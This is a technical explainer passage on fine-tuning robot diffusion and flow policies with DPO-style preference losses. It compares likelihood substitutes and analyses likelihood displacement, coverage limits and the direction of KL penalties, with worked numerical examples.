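Most diffusion policies replace the log-likelihood $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ that DPO needs with the denoising error, and flow policies replace it with the flow-matching error. RoDiF instead uses the likelihood of the whole sequence of denoising steps.

### Why the likelihood is intractable

Each denoising step draws $a^{k-1}$ from a Gaussian $p_\theta(a^{k-1}\mid a^k,s)$ with variance $\sigma_k^2$, whose mean $\mu_\theta$ depends on the predicted noise. The sequence from pure noise $a^K$ to the finished chunk $a^0$ is a chain, and its probability is a product:

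$$p_\theta(a^{0:K}\mid s) = \mathcal{N}(a^K;0,I)\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_\theta(a^{k-1}\mid a^k,s).$$

Every factor is easy to compute. But the robot executes only $a^0$, and many different chains end at the same $a^0$. Its likelihood adds them all up:

$$\pi_\theta(a^0\mid s) = \int p_\theta(a^{0:K}\mid s)\,da^1\cdots da^K .$$

*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) identifies this sum over paths as the obstacle to using DPO on image generators. For a chunk of 16 actions with 7 numbers each and 100 noise levels, the sum is an integral over 11,200 variables. Running the sampler many times hardly helps to estimate it, because almost every run ends at a different chunk from the recorded one.

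Cloning gets by with a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\log\pi_\theta(a^0\mid s)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(a^{0:K}\mid s)}{q(a^{1:K}\mid a^0)}\right].$$

Here $q$ is the forward process, which adds noise to the recorded chunk. Apart from constants and weights, the denoising error is the negative of this bound. Raising the bound raises the minimum possible likelihood, which is enough for cloning. DPO also has to lower the loser's likelihood relative to the winner's, and lowering a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the likelihood itself falls. Shan and colleagues argue that the usual bound is not enough because the two likelihoods enter the DPO loss with opposite signs, so they work with whole denoising chains.

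The standard sampler for a flow policy is deterministic, so a change of variables gives the exact log-likelihood of $a$. This is the log density of the noise $z$ that leads to $a$, minus the divergence of $v_\theta$ integrated along the path. Training on this formula would require running the flow backwards from every recorded chunk, computing a divergence at each step and differentiating the whole calculation. Preference methods for flow policies use a substitute that takes less computation.

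### From chains to squared errors

In 2023, Wallace and colleagues derived Diffusion-DPO, the denoising-error version of DPO, for image generation. Shan and colleagues adapted it to policies.

The derivation begins by giving a reward $R$ to the whole chain instead of the chunk alone. The reward of a chunk is then the average of $R$ over the chains that could have led to it. The KL penalty also moves to chains, so it becomes $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta(a^{0:K}\mid s),\,p_{\text{ref}}(a^{0:K}\mid s))$. This is never smaller than the KL between the two distributions of actions, because a policy now also pays for reaching the same actions by different chains. The algebra of the previous section works as before, and $Z(s)$ cancels if both chunks come from the same state. The margin inside the sigmoid is

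$$m=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(a^{w,0:K}\mid s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^{w,0:K}\mid s)}\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(a^{l,0:K}\mid s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^{l,0:K}\mid s)}\right].$$

Each expectation averages over the chains by which the policy itself would have reached the recorded chunk. These chains are hard to obtain because the sampler starts from noise and nobody can choose which chunk it will produce.

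Diffusion-DPO therefore uses the forward process to approximate the policy's intermediate denoising states. It adds noise to the recorded chunk and treats the result as a state the policy passed through. Shan and colleagues argue that this should be accurate because cloning has already trained the policy to roughly reverse the forward process, and their regulariser keeps fine-tuning from moving the policy far from that starting point.

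The remaining steps make the expression cheap. The log-probability of a chain is a sum over its steps, and the term for the starting noise is the same for policy and reference, so it drops out. A sum over $K$ steps equals $K$ times the average over a random step $k$. Given $a^0$ and $a^k$, the forward process makes $a^{k-1}$ Gaussian, so the average log-probability of a step is a negative KL divergence between two Gaussians plus a constant that also cancels. If their variances are equal, the KL depends only on the distance between their means:

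$$\mathrm{KL}_k = w_k\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(a^k,k,s)\right\|^2,\qquad w_k=\frac{(1-\alpha_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2\,\alpha_k(1-\bar\alpha_k)} .$$

Finally, Jensen's inequality moves the average over $k$ and the noise outside the log-sigmoid, so that training can use one random noise level per pair. With $e_\theta=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(a^k,k,s)\|^2$, and with the weights $w_k$ replaced by a constant, the loss is

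$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\Big(-\beta K\big[(e^w_\theta-e^w_{\text{ref}})-(e^l_\theta-e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)\right].$$

This loss falls when the policy denoises winners better than the reference does, or denoises losers worse. Shan and colleagues leave out the two reference errors and rely on their separate regulariser.

### What the denoising error gets wrong

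Using Jensen's inequality to move the average over noise levels outside the loss gives an upper bound. If the margin is 2 at one noise level and −2 at another, the average margin is 0, which gives a loss of 0.69, while averaging the two losses gives 1.13. In the gradient, both levels have weight 0.5 when the average is inside the loss. When it is outside, the level that ranks the pair correctly has weight 0.12 and the other has 0.88. The gap between the two losses is small when the margins are near zero, at about an eighth of the margins' variance.

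Replacing $w_k$ with a constant gives small errors in nearly clean chunks much less influence than the likelihood bound would. In the common linear schedule for images, with 1,000 levels and $1-\alpha_k$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02, the exact weight falls from 0.5 at the first level to about 0.01 by the hundredth (taking $\sigma_k^2=1-\alpha_k$). Luu and colleagues also keep the factor $K$, while Kim and colleagues omit it and Shan and colleagues absorb it into their coefficient, so a value of $\beta$ from one paper can be wrong by a factor of 20 or 100 in another.

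The use of the forward process is the more serious approximation. Splitting a chain's probability into that of its action and that of the rest of the chain gives its exact effect:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(a^{0:K}\mid s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^{0:K}\mid s)}\right]=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^0\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^0\mid s)}-\left(D_\theta-D_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $D_\theta$ is the KL divergence from the forward chains of $a^0$ to the chains by which the policy would reach it, and $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the reference. For a well-cloned reference, $D_{\text{ref}}$ is close to zero on the data. Fine-tuning has no reason to keep $D_\theta$ there, so the substitute tends to understate the log ratio, and the error can grow as the policy moves away from the reference. It cancels in the margin only if it is the same for winner and loser.

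In *Inversion-DPO*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that using the forward process to estimate an image's denoising chain introduces large errors, so they reconstruct the chain from the image instead. They start from the finished image and run DDIM, a sampler that can work without adding noise, backwards. Each backward step needs the network's prediction at a noise level it has not reached yet, so they use the prediction from the previous level. They report that training converges more than twice as fast as their baseline.

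A reconstructed chain is still approximate. According to *There and Back Again* (2024), the error in each inversion step propagates to the next, and the final noise deviates significantly from its intended distribution. Without added noise, every Gaussian step also shrinks to a single point and the log ratio between two policies is no longer finite, so Li and colleagues derive their loss with some noise left in. Their derivation assumes that the policy being trained produced the chain, but their pipeline reconstructs it with the reference model, so the derivation and the pipeline agree only at the start of fine-tuning.

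*InPO* (2025) also calls the random noise in Diffusion-DPO a rough approximation, and adds that a reward on the whole chain enlarges the space of decisions. Kim and colleagues change the target instead of the chain. They train one model on winners and another on losers, and use the two models' noise predictions where Diffusion-DPO uses the noise that was added. This worked better in their controlled comparisons. But they still obtain the noisy sample $a^k$ by forward noising, so their change removes only half of the approximation. None of the papers that propose these repairs tests them on robot actions.

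The original version is appealing largely because it needs little computation, with one evaluation of the policy and one of the reference per chunk. It also needs no record of how a chunk was produced, so it works on human demonstrations as well as the policy's own runs. Segments multiply the memory needed, because training has to hold the intermediate results of every step. Luu and colleagues found this prohibitive, so they evaluate only non-overlapping chunks. For a segment of 200 steps and chunks of 16, that leaves about 12 evaluations instead of 200.

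### The flow-matching error

For flow policies, the same idea gives an even shorter recipe. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, fine-tune VLAs with a flow-matching part that generates the actions. They follow Flow-DPO, a method for video generation, and take the flow-matching loss for a single chunk, averaged over flow times $u$ and noise vectors $z$. This error, $\ell_\theta$, stands in for $-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ up to a constant. The implicit reward of a chunk then depends on how far its error has fallen below the reference's:

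$$\hat r_\theta=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta\,(\ell_{\text{ref}}-\ell_\theta).$$

Take $\beta=10$ and suppose that the reference has an error of 0.10 on both chunks of a pair. After some training, the policy's error is 0.08 on the winner and 0.14 on the loser. The implicit rewards are

$$\hat r^w=5\,(0.10-0.08)=0.1,\qquad \hat r^l=5\,(0.10-0.14)=-0.2 .$$

The margin is 0.3, and the loss is $-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}(0.3)\approx 0.554$, down from 0.693 at the start. Two thirds of the margin comes from the policy fitting the loser less well. FlowPRO adds a proximal term that limits the size of each implicit reward.

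If the code averages the squared error over the 112 numbers in a chunk instead of summing it, $\beta$ has to be 112 times larger to give the same margin.

The errors in the example are averages over many draws of $u$ and $z$. Training normally uses very few, and some draws are much harder than others. Suppose a hard draw gives errors of 0.50 for the reference and 0.48 for the policy. The difference is still 0.02, so the implicit reward is still 0.1. If the policy were instead evaluated on a separate, easy draw, with an error of 0.05, the implicit reward would be 2.25, nearly all of it noise. The policy and reference should therefore be evaluated on the same draws. Luu and colleagues do this when fine-tuning GR00T N1.7, a VLA with 3 billion parameters. They also cap each per-step term at 0.2 and give the losing segment a quarter of the weight, neither of which follows from the Bradley–Terry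 model.

Wu and colleagues write the average over $u$ and $z$ inside the sigmoid, while Luu and colleagues write it outside. With a single draw per chunk, both forms lead to the same computation, which on average minimises the outside version. Jensen's inequality therefore has the same effect here as in the diffusion loss.

The flow-matching error does not equal $-\log\pi_\theta$ for the deterministic sampler that the robot runs. Converting the velocity network into a diffusion model with continuous noise levels gives a likelihood bound, but that bound weights the error differently. It multiplies the squared velocity error at flow time $u$ by $u/(1-u)$, which is 0.11 at $u=0.1$ and 9 at $u=0.9$. The flow-matching error weights all flow times equally, so errors late in the flow, when the sampler fills in the details of a movement, count for less than they would in the bound.

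This matters most for rare actions. In the post's example, with passes at −1 and +1 and an ideal network, a pass with probability one in a million has 4.6 times the negative log-likelihood of a pass with probability 5%, but only about 2.5 times the flow-matching error. When an already rare action becomes rarer, the implicit reward therefore changes less than the true log ratio would. The stand-in usually ranks actions sensibly, but $\beta$ no longer means exactly what it does in the DPO formula.

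### Keeping the chain

Vatsa and colleagues avoid both errors by storing every intermediate result when the policy acts. They describe the robot and its denoising as a single Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of acting step by step, and call it the Unified MDP. Its state at time $t$ is the environment's state together with the starting noise, $(a_t^K,s_t)$. Its action is the rest of the denoising chain, $(a_t^{K-1},\dots,a_t^0)$. The environment responds only to $a_t^0$, the reward depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t^0$, and each new step begins with fresh noise.

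The probability of such an action is a product of $K$ Gaussians, so its log ratio is a sum:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(a^{0:K-1}\mid a^K,s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^{0:K-1}\mid a^K,s)}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\|a^{k-1}-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2-\|a^{k-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2}.$$

This is exact for the stored chain and needs no forward process, no constant in place of the weights, and no random choice of $k$. Suppose that at one step, in one coordinate, the reference's mean differs from the stored value by 0.10 and the new policy's mean differs from it by 0.08. With $\sigma_k=0.1$, the step adds 0.18 to the log ratio. With $\sigma_k=0.01$, the same differences add 18. The method therefore needs a sampler that adds a reasonable amount of noise at every step, which rules out deterministic DDIM and the standard flow sampler. A diffusion sampler that adds no noise in its last step needs a minimum variance there.

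Vatsa and colleagues argue that the approximations in Shan and colleagues' method inevitably introduce bias, and that their own method avoids this by calculating the likelihood of the action directly. However, they calculate the likelihood of a chain. The chain's log ratio differs from the action's by the change in the log likelihood of the chain given its action.

Suppose the arm can reach the same left-hand pass through two chains, A and B, and the reference policy takes each in 25% of runs. After fine-tuning, the policy takes A in 45% of runs and B in 5%. It still goes left in 50% of runs, so the log ratio of the action is 0. But a stored copy of chain A has a log ratio of 0.59, and a stored copy of chain B has −1.61. The loss therefore scores the two chains differently, even though a judge watching the arm would see no difference.

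The problem remains after averaging. If the stored chains came from the reference, half of them are A and half B, and the mean log ratio is −0.51 instead of 0. In general, this mean is lower than the action's log ratio by the KL divergence between the reference's distribution of chains for that action and the new policy's. The denoising loss has the same kind of error. If cloning were perfect, the reference's chains would have the same distribution as the forward process's, and the two errors would be equal on average. Keeping the chain removes the mismatch between the reference and the forward process, along with the approximate weights and the averaging over $k$. It doesn't remove the difference between the log ratios of chains and actions, and it adds noise because each action comes with only one chain.

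Another gap comes from the starting noise. Since $a^K$ is part of the state, the normaliser is $Z(a^K,s)$, and it cancels only if both chains start from the same noise. Two separate runs almost never do, even at their first step. Suppose that under the reference, noise A leads to a left-hand pass with probability 0.9 and noise B with probability 0.1. Left earns 0.2 more than right, and $\beta=0.1$. If the winner went left from A and the loser went right from B, the judge's margin is 0.2, but the best policy's log ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, differ by only 0.06. The other 0.14 comes from starting from A rather than B, which the policy does not control. Training the policy to fit the judge's margin would therefore push its log ratios too far apart.

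Diffusion-DPO has a similar gap. It counts the starting noise as part of the chain, so the normaliser depends only on $s$ and cancels. But the optimal chain distribution in its formula may then make some starting noise more likely than the sampler does, since the sampler always draws from the same Gaussian. In both methods, the gap is small if a chain's endpoint depends mostly on the noise added during its steps, and large if it depends mostly on the starting noise.

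### What each substitute requires

The chain likelihood takes more storage and computation than the other two. The policies in Vatsa and colleagues' experiments use 4 to 20 denoising steps, so each decision requires storing 5 to 21 versions of the chunk instead of one. Training also evaluates the network at each step. These evaluations can run in parallel because their inputs are already fixed, and the reference's values need computing only once. Evaluating only a few random steps would reduce the computation, but the averaging problem would return.

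| Substitute | Stored besides the chunk | Evaluations per chunk in each update | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising error | nothing | 1 policy, 1 reference | usable |
| Flow-matching error | nothing | 1 policy, 1 reference | usable |
| Chain likelihood | $K$ noisy versions | $K$ policy; the reference's $K$ once, in advance | only with a reconstructed chain |

The last column shows the main practical limit. A person who steers a robot produces actions but no denoising chain. In FlowPRO, the winner of each pair is a correction by a human operator, and many of the comparisons in Luu and colleagues' work pair a demonstration with one of the policy's own runs. The chain likelihood of such winners can't be computed from the recorded actions alone. Their chains would have to be reconstructed by inversion, which introduces errors, or by adding noise, which is the approximation the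 method was meant to avoid. Stored chains also depend on the sampler that produced them, so changing the number of denoising steps later makes them useless.

It is still an open question whether the exact sum over steps leads to better policies. Vatsa and colleagues compare RoDiF with ordinary DPO on the same stored chains and with three other preference losses. They do not compare it with Shan and colleagues' method or any other loss based on denoising errors, so their results do not test the claim about bias.

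Some VLAs need no substitute for the likelihood because they turn each action into discrete tokens and generate them one at a time, as a language model generates text. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, so $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in the recorded chunk. One pass through the network gives the exact value, and the DPO loss applies as Rafailov and colleagues wrote it. The likelihood is that of the rounded action, since the policy can output only the values in its vocabulary.

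## Why can a policy leave its data although the loss contains a reference policy?

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the difference between two log ratios, the winner's and the loser's. If both fall by the same amount, the loss does not change, even though probability has moved from these two actions to actions that nobody compared. The reference policy appears in both log ratios, but the loss has no term for any other action.

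### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose the robot can take three actions in some state: the winner of a preference pair, the loser, and a third action that appears in no pair. Policies A and B are two possible results of fine-tuning the same reference policy.

| | Winner | Loser | Unseen action | Log ratios (winner, loser, unseen) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
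| Policy A | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59, −1.61, 0 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Policy B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | −1.61, −3.81, 2.20 | 1.79 | 2.22 |

Both policies raise the odds of the winner against the loser from 1 to 9, so under each policy the winner's log ratio exceeds the loser's by ln 9 = 2.20. Since β multiplies the same difference, the two losses are equal at every β. If judges pick the winner in 90% of comparisons, both losses are also the lowest possible at β = 1. Policy A does what the judges wanted, but Policy B takes the unseen action in 90% of runs and the winner only a fifth as often as before.

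The harm depends on the unseen action's reward. If the winner has a reward of 2.20 and the other two actions have a reward of 0, reward minus the reverse KL penalty is 1.45 for A, 0.99 for the reference and −1.60 for B. A policy can therefore minimize the loss and still be worse than it was before fine-tuning.

Either KL divergence would distinguish A from B, but training computes neither. Estimating the reverse KL requires samples from the policy being trained. Nine in ten samples from B would be the unseen action, which has a log ratio of 2.20, but DPO never draws these samples. The forward KL could be estimated almost entirely from the recorded actions, whose log ratios average −0.51 under A and −2.71 under B. However, the loss uses only the difference between the two log ratios, so it discards their sum and therefore their average.

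Among policies with the same margin as A and B, the forward KL is smallest when the unseen action has a probability of 10%, and the reverse KL is smallest when it has about 14%. Adding either KL as an explicit penalty would lead to a policy close to A.

Wu and colleagues call this gap in the loss likelihood underdetermination, a term from work on language models. The preference pairs determine a ratio of probabilities but not their level. Likelihood displacement occurs when training lowers that level.

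### What happened to the KL penalty

B can minimise the DPO loss without contradicting the loss's derivation from an objective with a reverse KL penalty, because every policy is the exact optimum of that objective for its own implicit reward. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove this as a lemma in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

At β = 1, the implicit rewards of policy B are its log ratios: −1.61 for the winner, −3.81 for the loser and 2.20 for the unseen action. Under these rewards, B has an average reward of 1.79 and a penalty of 1.79, for a net score of 0. The reference has no penalty but scores −2.22. B is therefore the best policy for this reward, even with the penalty included. But no judge gave the unseen action a reward of 2.20. The comparisons determine only the difference between the winner's and loser's rewards, and the unseen action's reward is a by-product of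 how training changed the network.

Comparing the winner with the unseen action would reveal the error. Under policy A's implicit rewards, judges would choose the winner 64% of the time, and under policy B's, 2%. Under the true rewards given above, they would choose it 90% of the time, and only one policy fits both comparisons. It gives the three actions probabilities of about 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. The penalty therefore constrains the policy only where the pairs connect the actions, either directly or through a chain of other comparisons.

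This also limits the equivalence between DPO and the two-stage route. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the equivalence requires the implicit reward to be right for every action. Supervised learning can at best make it right on average over actions like those in the data.

### How much coverage DPO needs

Song and colleagues formalize this in theorems about coverage, the extent to which the reference policy's actions include those of other policies. They consider a single choice in a given context and assume that the compared actions come from the reference policy. They also assume that DPO has learned well enough that its implicit reward matches the true reward with a mean squared error of at most ε over the reference policy's actions.

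Global coverage means that, for some constant $C$, no policy takes any action more than $C$ times as often as the reference does. If coverage holds, the DPO policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. When the reference never takes some action, coverage fails, and a policy can satisfy the accuracy assumption and still have an infinite reverse KL.

The proof uses three actions, of which the reference covers two. Suppose the reference gives each of those two a probability of 0.5, and the best policy at β = 1 gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If both implicit rewards are too low by 0.05, the probabilities become 0.86 and 0.095, and the remaining 5% has to go to the third action, which the reference never takes. At β = 0.1, with the rewards scaled so that the best policy stays the same, an error of 0.05 moves 39% there. A given error in the reward moves more probability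 when β is smaller.

These results hold for any single-step choice, not only for text. A diffusion policy gives every action some density, so the infinite KL does not strictly apply to it. But if the reference hits the post once in a million runs, $C$ is at least a million, and the guarantee is too weak to be useful at any realistic error. The theorem shows that a bad policy can fit the data, but not whether training would find it.

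The two-stage route needs less coverage. If the learned reward stays between $-R$ and $R$, for example because the code clips it, the optimised policy's reverse KL from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$. This is because its average reward minus the KL penalty must be at least the reference's average reward, and its average reward can be at most $2R$ higher than the reference's. The reference then only has to cover policies within that KL bound.

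This limit is still loose. With $R = 1$ and β = 0.1, it is 20, which would allow a policy to always take an action that has a probability of two in a billion under the reference policy. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio of probabilities can be exponentially large even when the KL is bounded, and conjecture that KL is too weak a penalty for a stronger guarantee.

### Why a KL penalty is weak offline

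Huang and colleagues focus on this weakness. Under a KL penalty, the best policy can take an action up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times as often as the reference does, where $R$ is now the range of the reward. At $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 22,000. They replace KL with a penalty based on the χ² divergence, so the factor grows only in proportion to $1/\beta$.

In one of their examples, retold here with routes in place of abstract actions, the reference policy takes an ordinary route worth 0.5 in half of its runs. It takes each of two rare routes once in 2,000 runs and a worthless route in the rest. One of the rare routes is worth 1 and the other nothing, but the learner does not know which.

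With 1,000 pairs, there is a 14% chance that neither rare route appears in the data. Both hypotheses then fit equally well, and the learner may settle on the wrong one. The penalty should keep the policy on the ordinary route, for which there is plenty of evidence, but at β = 0.05 DPO takes the worthless rare route in 96% of runs. At β = 0.1 it does so in 13%. At β = 0.5 the rare route is no longer a problem, but the policy takes the ordinary route only 73% of the time, because the penalty also keeps it close to the reference policy's errors. The best value is near 0.15, where the policy takes the ordinary route in 94% of runs, but there is no way to find that value from the data.

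At β = 0.05, every route that appears in the data loses probability, including the ordinary one, which always beats the worthless route in the true ranking. This is another case of likelihood displacement, caused here by restricting the learner to two policies, both of which extrapolate strongly to one of the rare routes.

Adding a cloning loss does not help in this example. The two candidate policies are mirror images, and the reference takes both rare routes equally often, so the cloning loss is the same for both policies. Huang and colleagues note that existing guarantees for DPO with a cloning loss assume a convex policy class, roughly one that contains every mixture of its members, and that large language models do not satisfy this assumption. They also state that a more elaborate construction makes DPO fail at every β.

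Their theorems, like those of Song and colleagues, cover single-step choices in general, but the experiments in both papers are on language models. In Song and colleagues' summarisation experiment, DPO's reverse KL from the reference reached 45 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 69 for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. These values are large for a method derived from a KL penalty, though KL is summed over all the words in a text.

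### Where the lost probability goes

The loss does not determine where the policy moves, so that depends on how the network generalises. Suppose the demonstrations pass the post at distances of 6 and 9 cm, and judges prefer 9. A network that represents distance as a single quantity may learn that wider is better and shift towards 12 cm, which lowers the probability of both recorded passes. This shift is an improvement if people do prefer 12 cm, but the cup will fall if the table ends there.

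Song and colleagues simulated both outcomes. In one experiment, each of 100 possible answers had 16 numerical features, and the reward was a linear function of the features. The 10,000 comparisons covered 50 of the answers, but not the best one. DPO lowered the average log probability of the preferred answers and raised the probability of the best answer. In the other experiment, 500 answers had no shared features, so comparing two of them gave no information about the rest. DPO again moved probability to answers outside the comparisons, but regardless of whether they were good.

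In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied which answers gain probability when preference training makes a language model less likely to give the preferred answer. They call this displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To exclude complications such as long answers or conflicting examples, they trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. The preferred answer's probability still fell by at least 0.21 in every run. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose.

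They explain this geometrically. A language model computes a vector $h$ from the text so far and scores each possible next word by the inner product of $h$ with that word's vector. A DPO step moves $h$ along the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the difference can point towards a word with quite a different meaning.

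For example, let "No" have the vector (1, 0.2), "Never" (1, −0.2) and "Yes" (−1, 1). Subtracting the second vector from the first gives (0, 0.4). For each unit of step size, moving $h$ in this direction raises the score of "No" by 0.08, lowers the score of "Never" by 0.08 and raises the score of "Yes" by 0.4. If the three words start with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, a step of size 5 changes them to 36%, 5% and 59%. The preferred word, "No", has become more likely relative to the rejected word, "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" is now the most likely of the three.

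The effect also appeared in realistic training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop more effectively than adding a cloning loss.

The theory behind this analysis assumes that training can adjust each internal vector freely, which is a simplification even for language models. It also relies on scores for discrete words, which diffusion and flow policies don't have, so it applies most directly to VLAs that generate actions as tokens. Still, robot data often contains similar pairs, such as two passes on the same side of the post that differ in only a few details, with one slightly smoother than the other. By analogy, it would be reasonable to expect a poorly controlled direction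 of change there too, but the theory doesn't establish this.

### Displacement in the denoising error

The same problem arises when the loss uses a substitute for the likelihood, because the loss still depends only on the margin between the winner's and loser's implicit rewards. In the earlier flow-matching example, the implicit reward was five times the fall in a chunk's error from the reference's 0.10, so errors of 0.08 on the winner and 0.14 on the loser gave a margin of 0.3. Errors of 0.30 and 0.36 give the same margin and therefore the same loss, even though both are at least three times the reference's error.

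The loss is biased toward raising the loser's error, because the winner's error cannot fall below zero and so can contribute at most 0.5 to the margin. If judges choose the winner 90% of the time, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2. At least 1.7 of that has to come from the loser, whose error must rise to 0.44 or more. A network that fits the loser that badly will often fit similar chunks badly too, possibly including the winner.

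We also can't tell from a larger error what the sampler will produce instead. In a three-action problem, probability that leaves two actions must go to the third, but in a flow policy a wrong velocity just sends the sample somewhere else. Wu and colleagues warn that preference training can lead VLAs to produce implausible control actions, far from both the winner and the loser. Shan and colleagues added their forward KL penalty because of the same concern.

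### Continuous actions and long tasks

For a robot, the third action in the example represents almost every action the arm could take. If the range of each number in a 112-number chunk is divided into a low and a high half, there are $2^{112}$ combinations, or about $5\times10^{33}$. A dataset of 1,000 preference pairs covers at most 2,000 of them. Wu and colleagues also observe that the two recorded chunks have probability zero under any policy with a continuous density.

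Real movements are smooth and fill only a tiny part of this space, so a network can generalise from a recorded chunk to its neighbours. This generalisation makes it possible to learn from so few pairs, but it also means that the network's smoothness, rather than the reference policy in the loss, determines behaviour between and beyond the recorded chunks.

*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines the effective support as the trajectories whose density is above a small threshold. Trajectories below the threshold are very unlikely to appear in a batch of trial runs, so nobody can compare them.

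A small chance of leaving the data at each decision becomes a much larger one over a long task. An episode of 300 steps in which the robot executes eight actions per chunk takes 38 decisions. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of an action outside the data, about 32% of episodes will contain at least one. Coverage also gets worse as the task gets longer. If a policy makes each decision in a sequence 1.2 times as likely as the reference does, it makes the whole sequence about 1,000 times as likely.

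The coverage theorems also leave out a difficulty specific to control. They assume that the contexts in use come from the same distribution as those in training, which is reasonable for prompts. But a robot's actions determine its next state, so one unusual action can take the arm to a position where the reference policy itself is unreliable and staying close to it would not bring the arm back.

### Would simpler precautions be enough?

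One reply is that policies A and B may both minimise the loss, but training starts from the reference policy, which is much closer to A, so stopping early should give a policy near A. Huang and colleagues' experiments partly support this. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model to write summaries and had GPT-4o compare the summaries with a baseline's.

| β | 1 pass through the data | 2 passes | 4 passes |
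|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55.8% | 50.3% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 14.7% | 3.4% | 0.5% |

The numbers are DPO's win rates. In a run of two passes, performance peaked after about half a pass and then declined. Early stopping would have prevented much of the damage if someone was measuring quality during training, which for a robot means repeated trials on hardware. The loss on held-out pairs can't replace those measurements, because A and B have the same loss there too. The average log ratio of held-out winners takes little compute and can serve as a warning sign, at 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B, but it would also flag the useful kind of displacement.

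The table also supports a larger β. In the three-action example, β cannot separate A from B, but it determines how far apart the winner and loser have to move. If judges choose the winner 90% of the time, the lowest loss requires winner-to-loser odds of 9 at β = 1 and 3.5 billion at β = 0.1. A smaller change leaves less opportunity for side effects, but with a large enough β the policy hardly learns. At β = 10, the odds rise only to 1.25, and the winner's probability goes from 45% to 50% if the unseen action keeps its 10%. When the judges always agree, no β limits how far apart the winner and loser move.

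Using fresh samples addresses the cause more directly. Song and colleagues' HyPO keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and adds a reverse KL penalty computed on new, unlabelled answers from the current model. In their summarisation experiment, this reduced the larger model's reverse KL from 69 to 49 and raised its win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. The smaller model also improved on both measures.

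A robot policy could do the same without moving the robot, by sampling new chunks in recorded states. It would need a usable estimate of each chunk's log ratio, which diffusion and flow policies lack, and the penalty would still not apply in states outside the recordings. New comparisons could cover those states. Once policy B takes the unseen action in nine runs out of ten, the next batch of pairs will include it, and judges can mark it down, but only after the robot has carried it out. Rho and colleagues collect new runs in every round, for both their own method and the DPO baseline.

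## Does the direction of the KL penalty matter?

FKPD, the method of Shan and colleagues, fine-tunes a diffusion policy on preferences and uses a forward KL penalty to keep it near its dataset. In their ablation, it did better than a version with reverse KL on five of six simulated tasks, and they conclude that forward KL is more effective at preventing out-of-distribution actions. But the two versions also differ in whether the penalty is explicit. FKPD computes its penalty on the dataset as a separate term, while the reverse KL version relies on the implicit penalty in the DPO loss, which has no term for actions outside the preference pairs. The ablation may therefore show only that a penalty should be explicit, whatever its direction.

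### From FKPD's objective to its loss

The first stage clones the dataset. The second stage starts from this objective, where $\mu$ is the weight of the forward KL penalty:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[r(\tau)]-\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}},\pi_\theta).$$

Shan and colleagues treat the two terms separately. They turn the penalty into a cloning anchor, measured by the denoising error on the dataset. For the reward they use the DPO loss without a reference policy described earlier, which they derive with an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$, as if the penalty were absent. Together, the two parts are

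$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(-\beta(e^w-e^l)\big)\right]+\mu\,\bar e,$$

where $e^w$ and $e^l$ are the policy's denoising errors on the winner and the loser, $\bar e$ is its average error on the dataset, and $\beta$ absorbs the number of denoising steps.

This is the first departure from the stated objective. For a single action, the exact solution of that objective is

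$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\mu\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}{\lambda(s)-r(s,a)},$$

where $\lambda(s)$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $\lambda(s)-\mu\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi^*$, so a DPO loss derived from the stated objective would compare plain ratios of probabilities instead of their logarithms. Denoising errors stand in for log-probabilities and don't fit that formula. FKPD's loss is better understood as a preference loss with a cloning anchor attached. The combination has a precedent in Diffusion-QL, from *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which trains a diffusion policy on a cloning loss plus a term that favours actions with a high estimated value.

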